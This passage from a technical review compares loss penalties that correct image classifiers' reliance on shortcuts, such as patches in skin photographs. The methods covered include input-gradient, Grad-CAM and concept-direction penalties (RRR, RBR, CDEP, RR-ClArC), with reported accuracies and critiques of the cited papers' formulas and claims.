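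The network switched gradually, using a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of masks. A complete switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but far fewer were enough when every training batch included some images with masks.

Later evidence for the penalty is stronger on Decoy MNIST than on real photographs. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the penalty also restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST to the level of plain MNIST. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested it on a wider range of data. They divided each test set into groups and reported the average accuracy over the groups and the accuracy in the worst group, which falls sharply if a network depends on a shortcut.

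| Dataset | Average, no penalty | Average, penalty | Worst group, no penalty | Worst group, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9% | 92.2% | 22.4% | 85.4% |
| Skin images with an added shortcut | 50.3% | 68.4% | 48.4% | 68.3% |
| Film reviews with an added shortcut | 50.0% | 71.4% | 0.1% | 64.7% |
| ISIC skin photographs | 82.0% | 72.5% | 51.7% | 63.0% |
| Plant photographs | 70.8% | 74.5% | 52.5% | 64.8% |

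The penalty raised both measures by a wide margin where the researchers had added the shortcut themselves. On the ISIC photographs, the worst group gained 11 points but the average fell by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalised network had become insensitive to both the marked and the relevant parts of these images, so it learned poorly from both. The gain on plant photographs is uncertain because the worst-group figure with the penalty has a standard deviation of about 20 points.

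They trace part of the problem to weight decay. The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples, and in a strongly curved network the gradient can be very different a short distance away. Heavy weight decay makes the penalty more effective by flattening the network, but it also flattens the response to relevant features. A successor method that also limits the gradient near each training example reached 97.0% on Decoy MNIST.

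### Setting the penalty weight

Researchers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this procedure favours a penalty too weak to remove it.

Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ₁ until the prediction loss and the weighted penalty are about the same size. On their data, accuracy on the shifted test set was also highest at this point. An approximate match is enough, since being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

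The λ₁ that balances the prediction loss and the penalty depends on when in training they are compared. In the two-class example with w = 2, the prediction loss at p = 0.9 is 0.105 and the penalty is 2.56, so a λ₁ of about 0.04 would balance them. At p = 0.99, the prediction loss is only 0.01 and the penalty is 3.84, so the balancing value falls to 0.003. Ross and colleagues matched the terms' initial sizes. An untrained network usually gives all classes similar probabilities, which makes the penalty very small, and this may be one reason they needed a λ₁ as large as 1,000.

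If λ₁ is too small, the network can keep using the shortcut with little penalty, or combine it with the right evidence as in the colour experiment. If λ₁ is far too large, the prediction loss becomes negligible and accuracy falls to chance. This fits the formula because a network that gives every class the same probability has a penalty of zero. In a two-dimensional example with a penalty on all inputs, Ross observed another failure, in which the network's gradients became zero only in certain regions, usually near the edge of the training data.

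Balancing the terms requires no new data, but it can't show whether the shortcut is gone. Dembinsky and colleagues instead tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a shifted test set. This favours the penalty as much as possible, yet penalties on gradients still improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points in their benchmark. Their approach also requires a shifted test set, which someone who has just discovered a shortcut may not have.

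### How much data a correction can save

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. Ross and colleagues measured this on their colour images, where the test data follow both rules, so a network can succeed with either. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without a mask, but fewer than 100 with a mask that marked everything except the corners as irrelevant.

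Much of this saving comes from the mask, which shows that 4 of the 25 pixels are sufficient. Less informative masks gave mixed results. Marking only the top-middle pixels as irrelevant improved accuracy for a given amount of data, and so did marking everything except them. Marking only the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough. That mask rules out the easier rule but doesn't show which pixels the other rule uses. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because its three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, whereas the four corners can match in only 4.

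Pukdee and colleagues offer a theory of such savings. They treat a correction as a constraint on explanations, for example that a model's input gradient must lie within a distance τ of a given one. Only some of the models that training could produce satisfy the constraint. With a smaller set to choose from, training is less likely to pick a model that fits the examples by luck. Their bound on the chosen model's error has roughly this form, where n is the number of labelled examples:

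error ≤ lowest error possible under the constraint + 2R_n + a term that shrinks as n grows

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the permitted models could fit random labels on n examples. The saving comes from the constraint lowering R_n. But a constraint that is wrong, or so strict that it excludes every good model, can also raise the lowest possible error. The bound also depends on how many examples have explanations, because a model can satisfy the constraint on a few examples and violate it on others.

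For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the limit on R_n falls when the angle between the model's gradient and the given one is constrained. They assume the data are spread evenly over a sphere. The usual limit is B/√n, where B is the largest permitted size of the weights. With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, and an angle of at most 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their formula multiplies this limit by about 0.10. Because the limit is proportional to 1/√n, about one hundredth as many labels then give the same value.

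A constraint that tight contains far more information than an ordinary mask. It nearly fixes the direction of the whole gradient, while a mask only sets some components to zero. For networks with one hidden layer, their bound also needs a tight constraint to improve on the standard one. τ must be below 2B/(3m), where m is the number of hidden units and B now limits the total size of the output weights. Roughly, the constraint must fix each unit's weight to within two thirds of the average weight.

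The theory also assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a shortcut that predicts the label in training also predicts it in testing, so a constraint that forbids the shortcut cannot lower the lowest possible error and may raise it. The bound can therefore explain why the colour network needed fewer examples, but not why a correction helps when the test distribution shifts, as in Decoy MNIST.

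Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect constraints on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. They took approximate gradients from simple hand-written rules, such as one that treats the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their training method alternates between finding a model that satisfies the constraint while staying close to the current one, and training the next model on the labels and on the constrained model's predictions for unlabelled examples. In most of the settings they tried, this method was more accurate than ordinary training or a simple penalty like that of Ross and colleagues but without weight decay. In experiments with artificial data and two-layer networks, the advantage was clearest when labels were scarce, and with enough labels, a method that used the unlabelled data but no explanations did equally well.

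## Choosing which explanation to penalise

Each input gradient measures the effect of a single pixel, but an ISIC photograph has almost 300,000 pixels, and a patch affects the diagnosis through many of them together. Several researchers have therefore kept the mask of Ross and colleagues but applied it to a different explanation. The choice of explanation affects how long training takes, which models the method can be used on, and how a network can lower the penalty while still using the shortcut.

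### Grad-CAM penalties

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which is also the layer that Grad-CAM uses. Later papers call this method RRR-G. If h stands for the values in that layer, the penalty is:

L_reasons = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂h_nd Σ_k c_k log p_nk)²

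The weights c_k compensate for rare classes, and the other symbols are the same as in the penalty on input gradients. The method needs a convolutional network and a mask shrunk to the layer's coarse grid. It takes less computation than penalising input gradients because the gradient passes back only through the layers after h.

Other papers use the name "RRR-G" for a penalty on the heatmap itself. Friedrich and colleagues define it as Σ_n (M_n · norm(GradCAM(x_n)))², where M_n is the mask and norm rescales the heatmap. *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning* (Hagos, Belton and colleagues, 2023) uses Σ_n M_n · GradCAM(x_n), without squaring or rescaling. Results for "RRR-G" in different papers may therefore come from different losses.

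Schramowski and colleagues tested their version on images of sugar beet leaf discs, some infected with a leaf-spot disease. A network given hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 99%, but its heatmaps showed that it was using the agar jelly under the leaves. With a penalty on the agar, its balanced accuracy was 95%.

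They then replaced the agar in the test images with a uniform value. When this value was the average over whole training images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected network scored 82%. When it was the average over the background only, the scores were 81% and 87%. The penalty changed what the network relied on, but how much it helped depended on the replacement value. On ordinary colour images of the same leaves, the penalty didn't fully stop the network from using the background.

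Hagos and colleagues proposed a variant that finds where the heatmap overlaps the marked shortcut and sets the penalty according to how far that overlap lies from the centre of the relevant object. It reached 90.4% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, compared with 89.4% for the penalty on input gradients. The 89.4% matches the figure Friedrich and colleagues reported for a different network, so the one-point difference may have nothing to do with the loss.

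### Influence functions and contextual decomposition

An influence function estimates how changing a training example would change a model's prediction on a test example:

I = −∇_θ L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_x ∇_θ L(z)

Here z is the training example, x its input, θ the network's parameters and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those parameters. In 2021, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, simplified this for training by dropping the test example and replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix. The remaining factor, ∇_x ∇_θ L(z), describes how a small change to each pixel would alter the update that the image makes to the parameters. Summing over the parameters gives one number per pixel, I_nd. Their method, RBR, multiplies it by the input gradient G_nd:

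L_reasons = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · I_nd · G_nd)²

The penalty contains a product, so a network can bring it to zero by shrinking either factor and leaving the other large. Shao and colleagues also allow mask values of −1 for features that the network should use. As printed, the formula would penalise these features too, because squaring removes the sign.

RBR needs a differentiable model, and training with it involves third derivatives. Shao and colleagues trained a very small network on Decoy MNIST in 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with the penalty on input gradients, though RBR needed fewer passes through the data to correct the network. With the convolutional network that Friedrich and colleagues used, RBR took about twice as long as the input-gradient penalty.

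Contextual decomposition, the explainer behind Rieger and colleagues' CDEP, splits a network's raw class scores into two parts, g(x) = β(x) + γ(x). The first part comes from a chosen region S and the second from everything else. The split starts at the input and continues through every layer, so each type of layer needs a rule for dividing its output. Friedrich and colleagues give the penalty as:

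L_explanation = Σ_n Σ_S |β(x_n,S) − t_n,S|

The target t is zero for a region marked as irrelevant. If a "benign" score of 5 consists of 3 from the patch and 2 from the rest of the image, the penalty is 3. Since β measures a region's whole contribution, it should also detect a patch whose presence matters but whose exact colour doesn't. The input gradient is close to zero in that case. CDEP needed the most graphics-card memory of the methods that Friedrich and colleagues compared.

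### Losses that compare the explanation with the right evidence

The original version of HINT was designed for visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) describes HINT's penalty as a ranking loss, which compares the order of importance that people give to the objects in the picture with the order given by the network's gradients. If people rank the dog above the sofa but the gradients rank the sofa above the dog, that pair adds to the loss. The version that Friedrich and colleagues tested requires the heatmap to match the mask, which is a much stricter target than matching the order, so results for one version are weak evidence about the other.

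Ying and colleagues use two other losses. Both first scale the explanation e to length 1.

- Invariance adds up the absolute attributions on features marked as unimportant: L = Σ_{d outside the mask} |e_d|.
- Alignment measures the angle between the explanation and the human mask m: L = 1 − cos(e, m). The paper prints only the cosine, but a loss to be minimised needs the minus sign.

The invariance loss can reach zero no matter how the network distributes its attribution over the relevant features. The alignment loss reaches zero only if the attribution is proportional to the mask, so with a mask of zeros and ones, the network must spread its attribution evenly over the marked area.

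In a test on computer-generated scenes with exact masks, Ying and colleagues changed the mix of question types between training and testing. Accuracy on the shifted test set was 36.8% with ordinary training, 38.0% with HINT's ranking loss, 38.9% with Invariance and 41.6% with Alignment. On two datasets of natural photographs, the ranking loss changed accuracy by +0.2 and −1.4 points.

They also tried several explainers inside these losses. One was expected gradients, a cheaper relative of Integrated Gradients that replaces the single neutral image with images x′ drawn from the training data:

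e_d = average over x′ and a of (x_d − x′_d) · ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_d

Here a is a random number between 0 and 1, and f is the model's output. The explainer needs only a differentiable model, and the computation it requires grows with the number of random draws per example. Plain input gradients worked better than expected gradients and better than methods that remove features and observe the effect. Ying and colleagues gave all explainers similar amounts of computation, so those that need more computation per sample may have done worse because they had too few samples.

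### Why the scale of the explanation matters

If a skin classifier's attributions are 0.6 for the lesion and 0.3 for the patch, a squared penalty on the patch is 0.09. Training can cut this penalty to 0.0225 by halving both attributions, even though the patch still matters half as much as the lesion. Invariance and Alignment avoid this problem because they scale the explanation first. After the halving, Invariance stays at 0.45 and Alignment at 0.11.

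A network can shrink the penalty used by Schramowski and colleagues without changing any of its predictions. If the values in the last convolutional layer become ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, every output stays the same. But the gradients with respect to those values become ten times smaller, and the penalty squares them, so it becomes a hundred times smaller. Weight decay limits this, because producing larger values requires larger weights, and the sugar beet results show that the penalty can still change the network's behaviour. A penalty on the Grad-CAM heatmap can't be reduced this way, because the heatmap multiplies the gradients by the layer's values and the two changes cancel out.

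Rescaling also stops a few images with very large raw heatmaps from dominating the loss, which is why Faruqui and Dubey rescale every heatmap to between 0 and 1. But a rescaled penalty depends only on relative attribution. If the lesion's attribution rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the patch's stays at 0.3, Invariance falls from 0.45 to 0.24, even though the patch affects the output as much as before. More attribution on an unmarked shortcut, such as the dark corners in some ISIC photographs, would also lower the penalty.

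### Accuracy on three datasets

Friedrich and colleagues compared five of these penalties with CE, which adds counterexamples to the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. They used a small convolutional network for the two benchmarks with grey squares and a larger pretrained one for ISIC19, a 2019 release of the skin photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, training time on Decoy MNIST, and the penalty weights for the two benchmarks.

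| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19 | Time (seconds) | λ (MNIST; Fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 96 | – |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 492 | 10; 100 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 291 | 1; 1 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 1,009 | 100,000; 100,000 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 451 | 1,000,000; 1,000,000 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 286 | 1,000; 0.1 |
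| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 178 | – |

Without the squares, the same network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. RRR, the penalty on input gradients, reached this level on both benchmarks but took five times as long as ordinary training, compared with about three times for the Grad-CAM methods and more than ten times for RBR.

A good penalty weight for one explainer does not carry over to another, because the raw penalties differ so much in size. Friedrich and colleagues chose each weight by accuracy on the shifted test set, which favours every method. Even so, some training runs collapsed, especially with RBR, HINT and CDEP, and the researchers had to cap the penalty to prevent this.

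The lower scores on the clothing pictures have different causes. With RRR-G and CDEP, training accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 90%, so these penalties also interfered with learning to recognise clothes. HINT kept a training accuracy of 99% but remained at 58% on the test set. Its penalty had a weight of 0.1 on the clothing pictures, compared with 1,000 on the digits, so it may have been too weak to have an effect.

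No method improved accuracy on ISIC19, but the test set could hardly have shown an improvement because Friedrich and colleagues had removed the images with patches. Neither test set contained a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. This is the dangerous case, in which Nauta and colleagues' network lost most of its sensitivity.

Their second test set kept the same malignant images but used benign images with patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on it, 4.6 points more than on the set without patches. Friedrich and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the networks still use the patch to some extent. RRR widened the gap to 6.1 points and RRR-G narrowed it only to 3.9. The lesions with patches come from children and may be easier to classify, which could explain part of the gap.

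### The wrong-reason score and overfitting to one explainer

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the shortcut each explanation still highlighted. Their wrong-reason score is:

WR = Σ(b · M) / ΣM

M marks the shortcut. To obtain b, they set negative attributions to zero, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and set each pixel above a threshold, such as the average over the test set, to one. A score of 100% means the explanation highlights the entire shortcut. The table gives average scores in percent for three explainers: input gradients (G), Grad-CAM (C) and LIME (L).

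| Method | MNIST: G | C | L | Fashion: G | C | L | ISIC19: G | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
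| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| CE | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

RRR penalises input gradients directly, and it brings the score to zero on both benchmarks when they are the explainer. On Decoy MNIST, the same network still scores 13.3 with Grad-CAM and 32.1 with LIME. RRR-G likewise has its lowest scores on Decoy MNIST and ISIC19 with Grad-CAM. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods overfit to the explainer used in training. The effect partly carries over to other explainers, however, since RRR roughly halves the LIME score on both benchmarks.

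The remaining scores don't prove that the RRR network still uses the square. The test images have squares of random shades, so relying on them would reduce accuracy, yet the network is as accurate as one trained without squares. CE has no explanation in its loss and reaches almost the same accuracy on Decoy MNIST, with similar scores for Grad-CAM (14.7) and LIME (36.9). These explainers may give such scores to a network that largely ignores the square. RRR's score of zero with input gradients is more suspicious. CE scores 7.3 on the same measure, so RRR's lower score probably reflects direct optimisation rather than a more thorough correction.

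HINT shows that accuracy can improve while the wrong-reason score gets worse. On Decoy MNIST, its accuracy rose by 17.7 points, but its Grad-CAM score also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8, even though HINT trains on Grad-CAM explanations. Five of the 54 scores rose, although Friedrich and colleagues write that the scores fell for all methods on all datasets.

On ISIC19, most scores fell while accuracy stayed the same or dropped. RRR-G reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 with no change in accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues see the lower scores as evidence that the methods work. But here too, a reviewer's judgement of a network can depend on which explainer produced the heatmap. CDEP lowered the Grad-CAM score to 5.4 but raised the LIME score to 67.4.

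Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with Invariance and Alignment. They trained with plain input gradients and tested six explainers. The share of attribution on the object rose most reliably for gradient-based explainers, including Integrated Gradients. The gains were weaker and less consistent for LIME, occlusion (which covers parts of the image) and SHAP (which divides a prediction among features by their average contribution). An explainer from a different family is therefore a better check on a correction than the one in the loss, though it still measures an explanation rather than the network's behaviour.

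### Loss designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs mostly keep Grad-CAM and change the mask or the comparison. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a second network, the masker, to produce the masks. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between two steps:

1. Update the masker so that the classifier is confident in the correct label when it sees only the masked-in area and not when it sees only the rest. Extra terms keep the mask small and smooth.
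2. Update the classifier with the prediction loss and a penalty on the difference between its heatmap and the mask, measured by cross-entropy. Another term encourages consistent heatmaps when the method blends two images of the same class.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on shifted data, using four photo collections that share five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others, which gives 12 combinations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 combinations and did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Its accuracy averaged 65.9% over all 12, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

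ALIGN uses no human annotations, which limits what it can correct. If a skin classifier relies on patches to predict "benign", a mask that keeps the patch makes the classifier confident in that label, and the masker's loss rewards this confidence. The classifier's penalty would then reinforce its reliance on patches.

Hong and colleagues also replaced the learned masks with fixed ones from the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects. Accuracy was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower on all four collections than with no masks, although they write that the fixed masks helped. Masks based only on pixel brightness did better than the Segment Anything masks on all four. These tests used images from the same collection as the training data, so they don't show which masks help under a distribution shift.

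The two chest X-ray papers by Faruqui and Dubey penalise the share of strong heatmap evidence that falls outside the radiologists' boxes. The first paper uses a threshold to turn the heatmap into zeros and ones before computing this share. As printed, that formula can't train a network, because a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes a zero into a one. Since the penalty fell during training, the software presumably did something else. The later, class-specific version keeps the heatmap values above the threshold, which gives training a usable gradient.

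The first paper also compares seven scores from which to compute Grad-CAM. One is z₁, the network's raw score for "disease". The other six are the plain, absolute and squared values of z₁ − z₀ and p₁ − p₀, where z₀ is the raw score for "no disease" and p₁ and p₀ are the corresponding probabilities. Faruqui and Dubey report the best heatmaps with (z₁ − z₀)² and suggest that raw scores provide better gradients than probabilities.

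The algebra doesn't support that explanation. With two classes, p₁ − p₀ depends only on z₁ − z₀, so the gradients of all six differences are multiples of one another. Rescaling the heatmap removes this constant factor, so the six options give the same heatmap, apart from rounding, for any diseased X-ray that the network classifies correctly. The reported differences between the options must come from misclassified images, rounding or chance. The researchers trained only one network for each combination of score, disease and penalty weight.

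Accuracy was similar for most scores, and in the one training run the paper shows in detail, the penalty lowered peak accuracy by about one point. In Faruqui and Dubey's class-specific experiments, a small penalty weight produced most of the effect. In their convolutional network, the share of heat inside the correct boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.553 at a weight of 0.1 and to 0.625 at a weight of 1. They also trained three transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process these together. They had to rearrange the patches into a grid to compute Grad-CAM for two of them, and for all three they treated Grad-CAM's gradient-based weights as constants, which avoids differentiating twice. Neither paper tested the networks on shifted data, so those with better heatmaps could still fail at another hospital just as the originals would.

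## Penalising concepts inside the network

A pixel mask can mark pixels a network should ignore, but it can't express an instruction such as "never use the colour of the object", because the object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A small convolutional network scored 100% in training and 23% at test. It mistook a zero in the colour of the training nines for a nine, even though its Grad-CAM heatmap correctly highlighted the digit.

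### Correcting a table of object properties

Stammer and colleagues let people correct explanations that name properties. Their neuro-symbolic model has two parts. The first, trained beforehand on labelled scenes, turns an image into a table with one row per object and columns for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second classifies the image from the table alone. Integrated Gradients then scores the table's entries instead of the pixels, and a person's correction becomes a mask over the table.

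They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. The second class has a similar shortcut in a sphere's material, and the third has none. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

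| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no correction | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional network, heatmaps corrected | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic model, no correction | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic model, table corrected | 91.3 | 95.0 |

Correcting heatmaps barely helped on the smaller dataset, though it gained almost five points on the larger one. Correcting the table helped on both. But the two kinds of feedback contained different amounts of information. Stammer and colleagues simulated the users, giving the convolutional network outlines of the relevant objects and the neuro-symbolic model the complete rule for each class, which someone who knew it could program directly.

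A separate experiment used a single rule, "not grey", which is closer to a real objection. The rule penalised the gradient on the grey entry for every object in every training image. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Grey was irrelevant to those classes too, so the penalty evidently disrupted more than the shortcut.

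This approach also requires a table that includes the property in question. Someone has to choose the table's columns and label enough scenes to train the first part of the model, which is easy for computer-generated cubes and spheres but much harder for skin lesions.

### A concept as a direction in the activations

An ordinary network's activations may represent concepts such as "grey" or "patch", even though the network has no separate variable for them. The activations of a layer with m units are a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. If adding a patch to different photographs tends to move their points in the same direction, that direction can represent the patch. It is usually called a concept activation vector.

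Finding the direction requires only a yes-or-no label for whether the concept is present in each image. Labelling takes less work than drawing masks and also works for concepts with no location, such as brightness. The common method is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those without it, and use its weights as the direction.

That method can give the wrong direction. Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to the patch plus some background noise, and the second only to the same noise. The best classifier cancels the noise by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding a patch changes only the first unit, so the patch's true direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees away.

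Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead use a direction based on the covariance between activations and labels:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, t is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and bars denote averages. Because t is either 0 or 1, h points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. In the two-unit example, the noise averages out and h points along (1, 0).

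To check the estimates, they inserted a known artefact into images and measured the cosine between each estimated direction h and the average change the artefact caused in activations. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On three datasets with VGG-16, a standard image network, the covariance method scored above 0.9, while the classifier methods scored below 0.6. Heatmaps of the estimated directions looked equally sensible for all methods on those datasets, so a person checking only the heatmaps would not have noticed the error.

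The choice of images also affects the estimated direction. In the ISIC photographs, patches appear only beside benign lesions, so comparing all images with patches to all images without them would partly compare benign lesions with malignant ones, and the resulting direction would mix "patch" with "benign". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, therefore recommend estimating the direction within a single class. This can leave few usable images if the shortcut is very strongly tied to the label. In one version of their datasets, only 8 of the 400 training images in each class go against the correlation.

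### Penalising sensitivity along the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, fine-tunes a trained network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept. ClArC stands for class artifact compensation, an earlier family of methods that also use concept directions. The penalty for one image is:

L_explanation = (∇_a [m · f(a)] · h)²

The function f(a) gives the class scores that the later layers compute from the activations a, and the list of weights m selects which classes to correct. The gradient measures how the selected scores respond to each unit. Multiplying it by the concept direction h gives their response to a small step in that direction. If the gradient is (0.5, 2) and h is (1, 0), the product is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25, with no contribution from the strong response to the second unit.

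Apart from m, the RR-ClArC penalty is the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with activations in place of pixels and a direction in place of the mask. On VGG-16, it lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the penalty on pixels.

The layers up to and including the chosen one have to stay frozen. Otherwise, training could move the shortcut to a different direction and undo the correction, as Delzer and Bender explain for a related method.

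Dreyer and colleagues tested four shortcuts. They created three by brightening hand X-rays from one age group, hiding a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in some melanoma photographs, and stamping a time on photographs of one kind of fish. The fourth occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where people with visible collars are rarely blonde. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on images with the shortcut.

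| Method | Bone age | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Penalty on pixels | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Direction removed (P-ClArC) | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Direction added everywhere (A-ClArC) | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
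| Penalty on direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on images with the shortcut, on all four datasets and with all three networks tested. Its advantage over the pixel penalty was largest where the shortcut covered the whole image. The mask then covered the whole image too, so the pixel penalty discouraged the network from using the bones or the lesion as well as the shortcut.

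The evidence is weaker for the collar, the one natural shortcut. A collar has a location, so a mask can mark it. RR-ClArC led the pixel penalty by only 1.4 points on VGG-16 and 0.6 on ResNet-18, less than the standard errors.

The shortcut could still affect a network that had low sensitivity along h. On the skin lesions, RR-ClArC cut VGG-16's average sensitivity by 97%, but accuracy was still 17 points lower on images with the hidden message than on clean ones. The penalty covers only small steps along one estimated direction, and inserting the message can move the activations further and partly in other directions.

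An inaccurate direction makes this worse. Suppose the penalty in the two-unit example uses the classifier's direction, (1, −1). A network with a gradient of (1, 1) then has a penalty of zero, although it responds fully to the patch. Training could reach this point by making the network more sensitive to the noise in the second unit, without changing its response to the patch. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with artificial shortcuts, the covariance direction also gave the highest accuracy after correction.

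### Removing the direction

A more direct approach is to remove the concept from the activations so that later layers can't use it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces the activations a with:

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. If an image has a value of 3 along the patch direction and images without patches average 0.5, the method changes the 3 to 0.5. Every image then has the same value along that direction, and the network may need no further training.

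Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead sets the value to the average for images with the shortcut, then fine-tunes the later layers. Since every image now appears to have a patch, the patch no longer helps predict the label.

Removal worked about as well as the penalty in two columns of the table, but it did much more damage when it failed. It cut VGG-16's accuracy on clean CelebA images from 93.7% to 56.6%. On EfficientNet-B0, another image network, removal cut accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%, while RR-ClArC cut it to 78.7%. Unlike a penalty, removal doesn't let the network keep using a direction that it needs.

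Removing a concept also affects every class. A network doesn't need a timestamp to recognise a fish, but it may need similar features to recognise a digital clock. With RR-ClArC, the weights in m can restrict the penalty to the fish class. Dreyer and colleagues found that on VGG-16 this preserved accuracy on clocks and similar classes, while both P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced it. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC increased accuracy on these classes, because setting the concept to the same value in every image can also add it where it was weak.

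*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a compromise. Its method finds the direction from the update to the network's weights, without concept labels, and then changes the weight gradients so that training doesn't learn the spurious correlation. The concept stays in the activations, so the network can still use what it legitimately learned about it before fine-tuning.

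Other recent methods also look for the direction without asking a person. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's activations into candidate concepts and uses gradients to find suspicious ones. Suppressing the suspicious concepts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) treats the internal features that correlate most strongly with the label as likely shortcuts. But good evidence also correlates with the label, so correlation alone can't distinguish a patch in a skin photograph from the shape of the lesion. Someone still has to judge what each direction represents.

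### When the direction overlaps with a useful concept

Even a direction that correctly describes the average difference between two sets of images may contain more than one concept. In CelebA, beards and neckties often appear together, so a direction estimated from images with neckties also contains some "beard". When Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues added the "necktie" direction to an image generator's internal representation of a portrait, the new portrait had a necktie, but also a moustache and glasses (*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, 2025).

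The same overlap makes removal harmful. If the directions for a shortcut and a useful concept have a cosine of 0.6, removing the shortcut's direction leaves the useful one with 80% of its length. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% remains.

Erogullari and colleagues reduce the overlap by estimating all the directions together, with this loss:

L = L_directions + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

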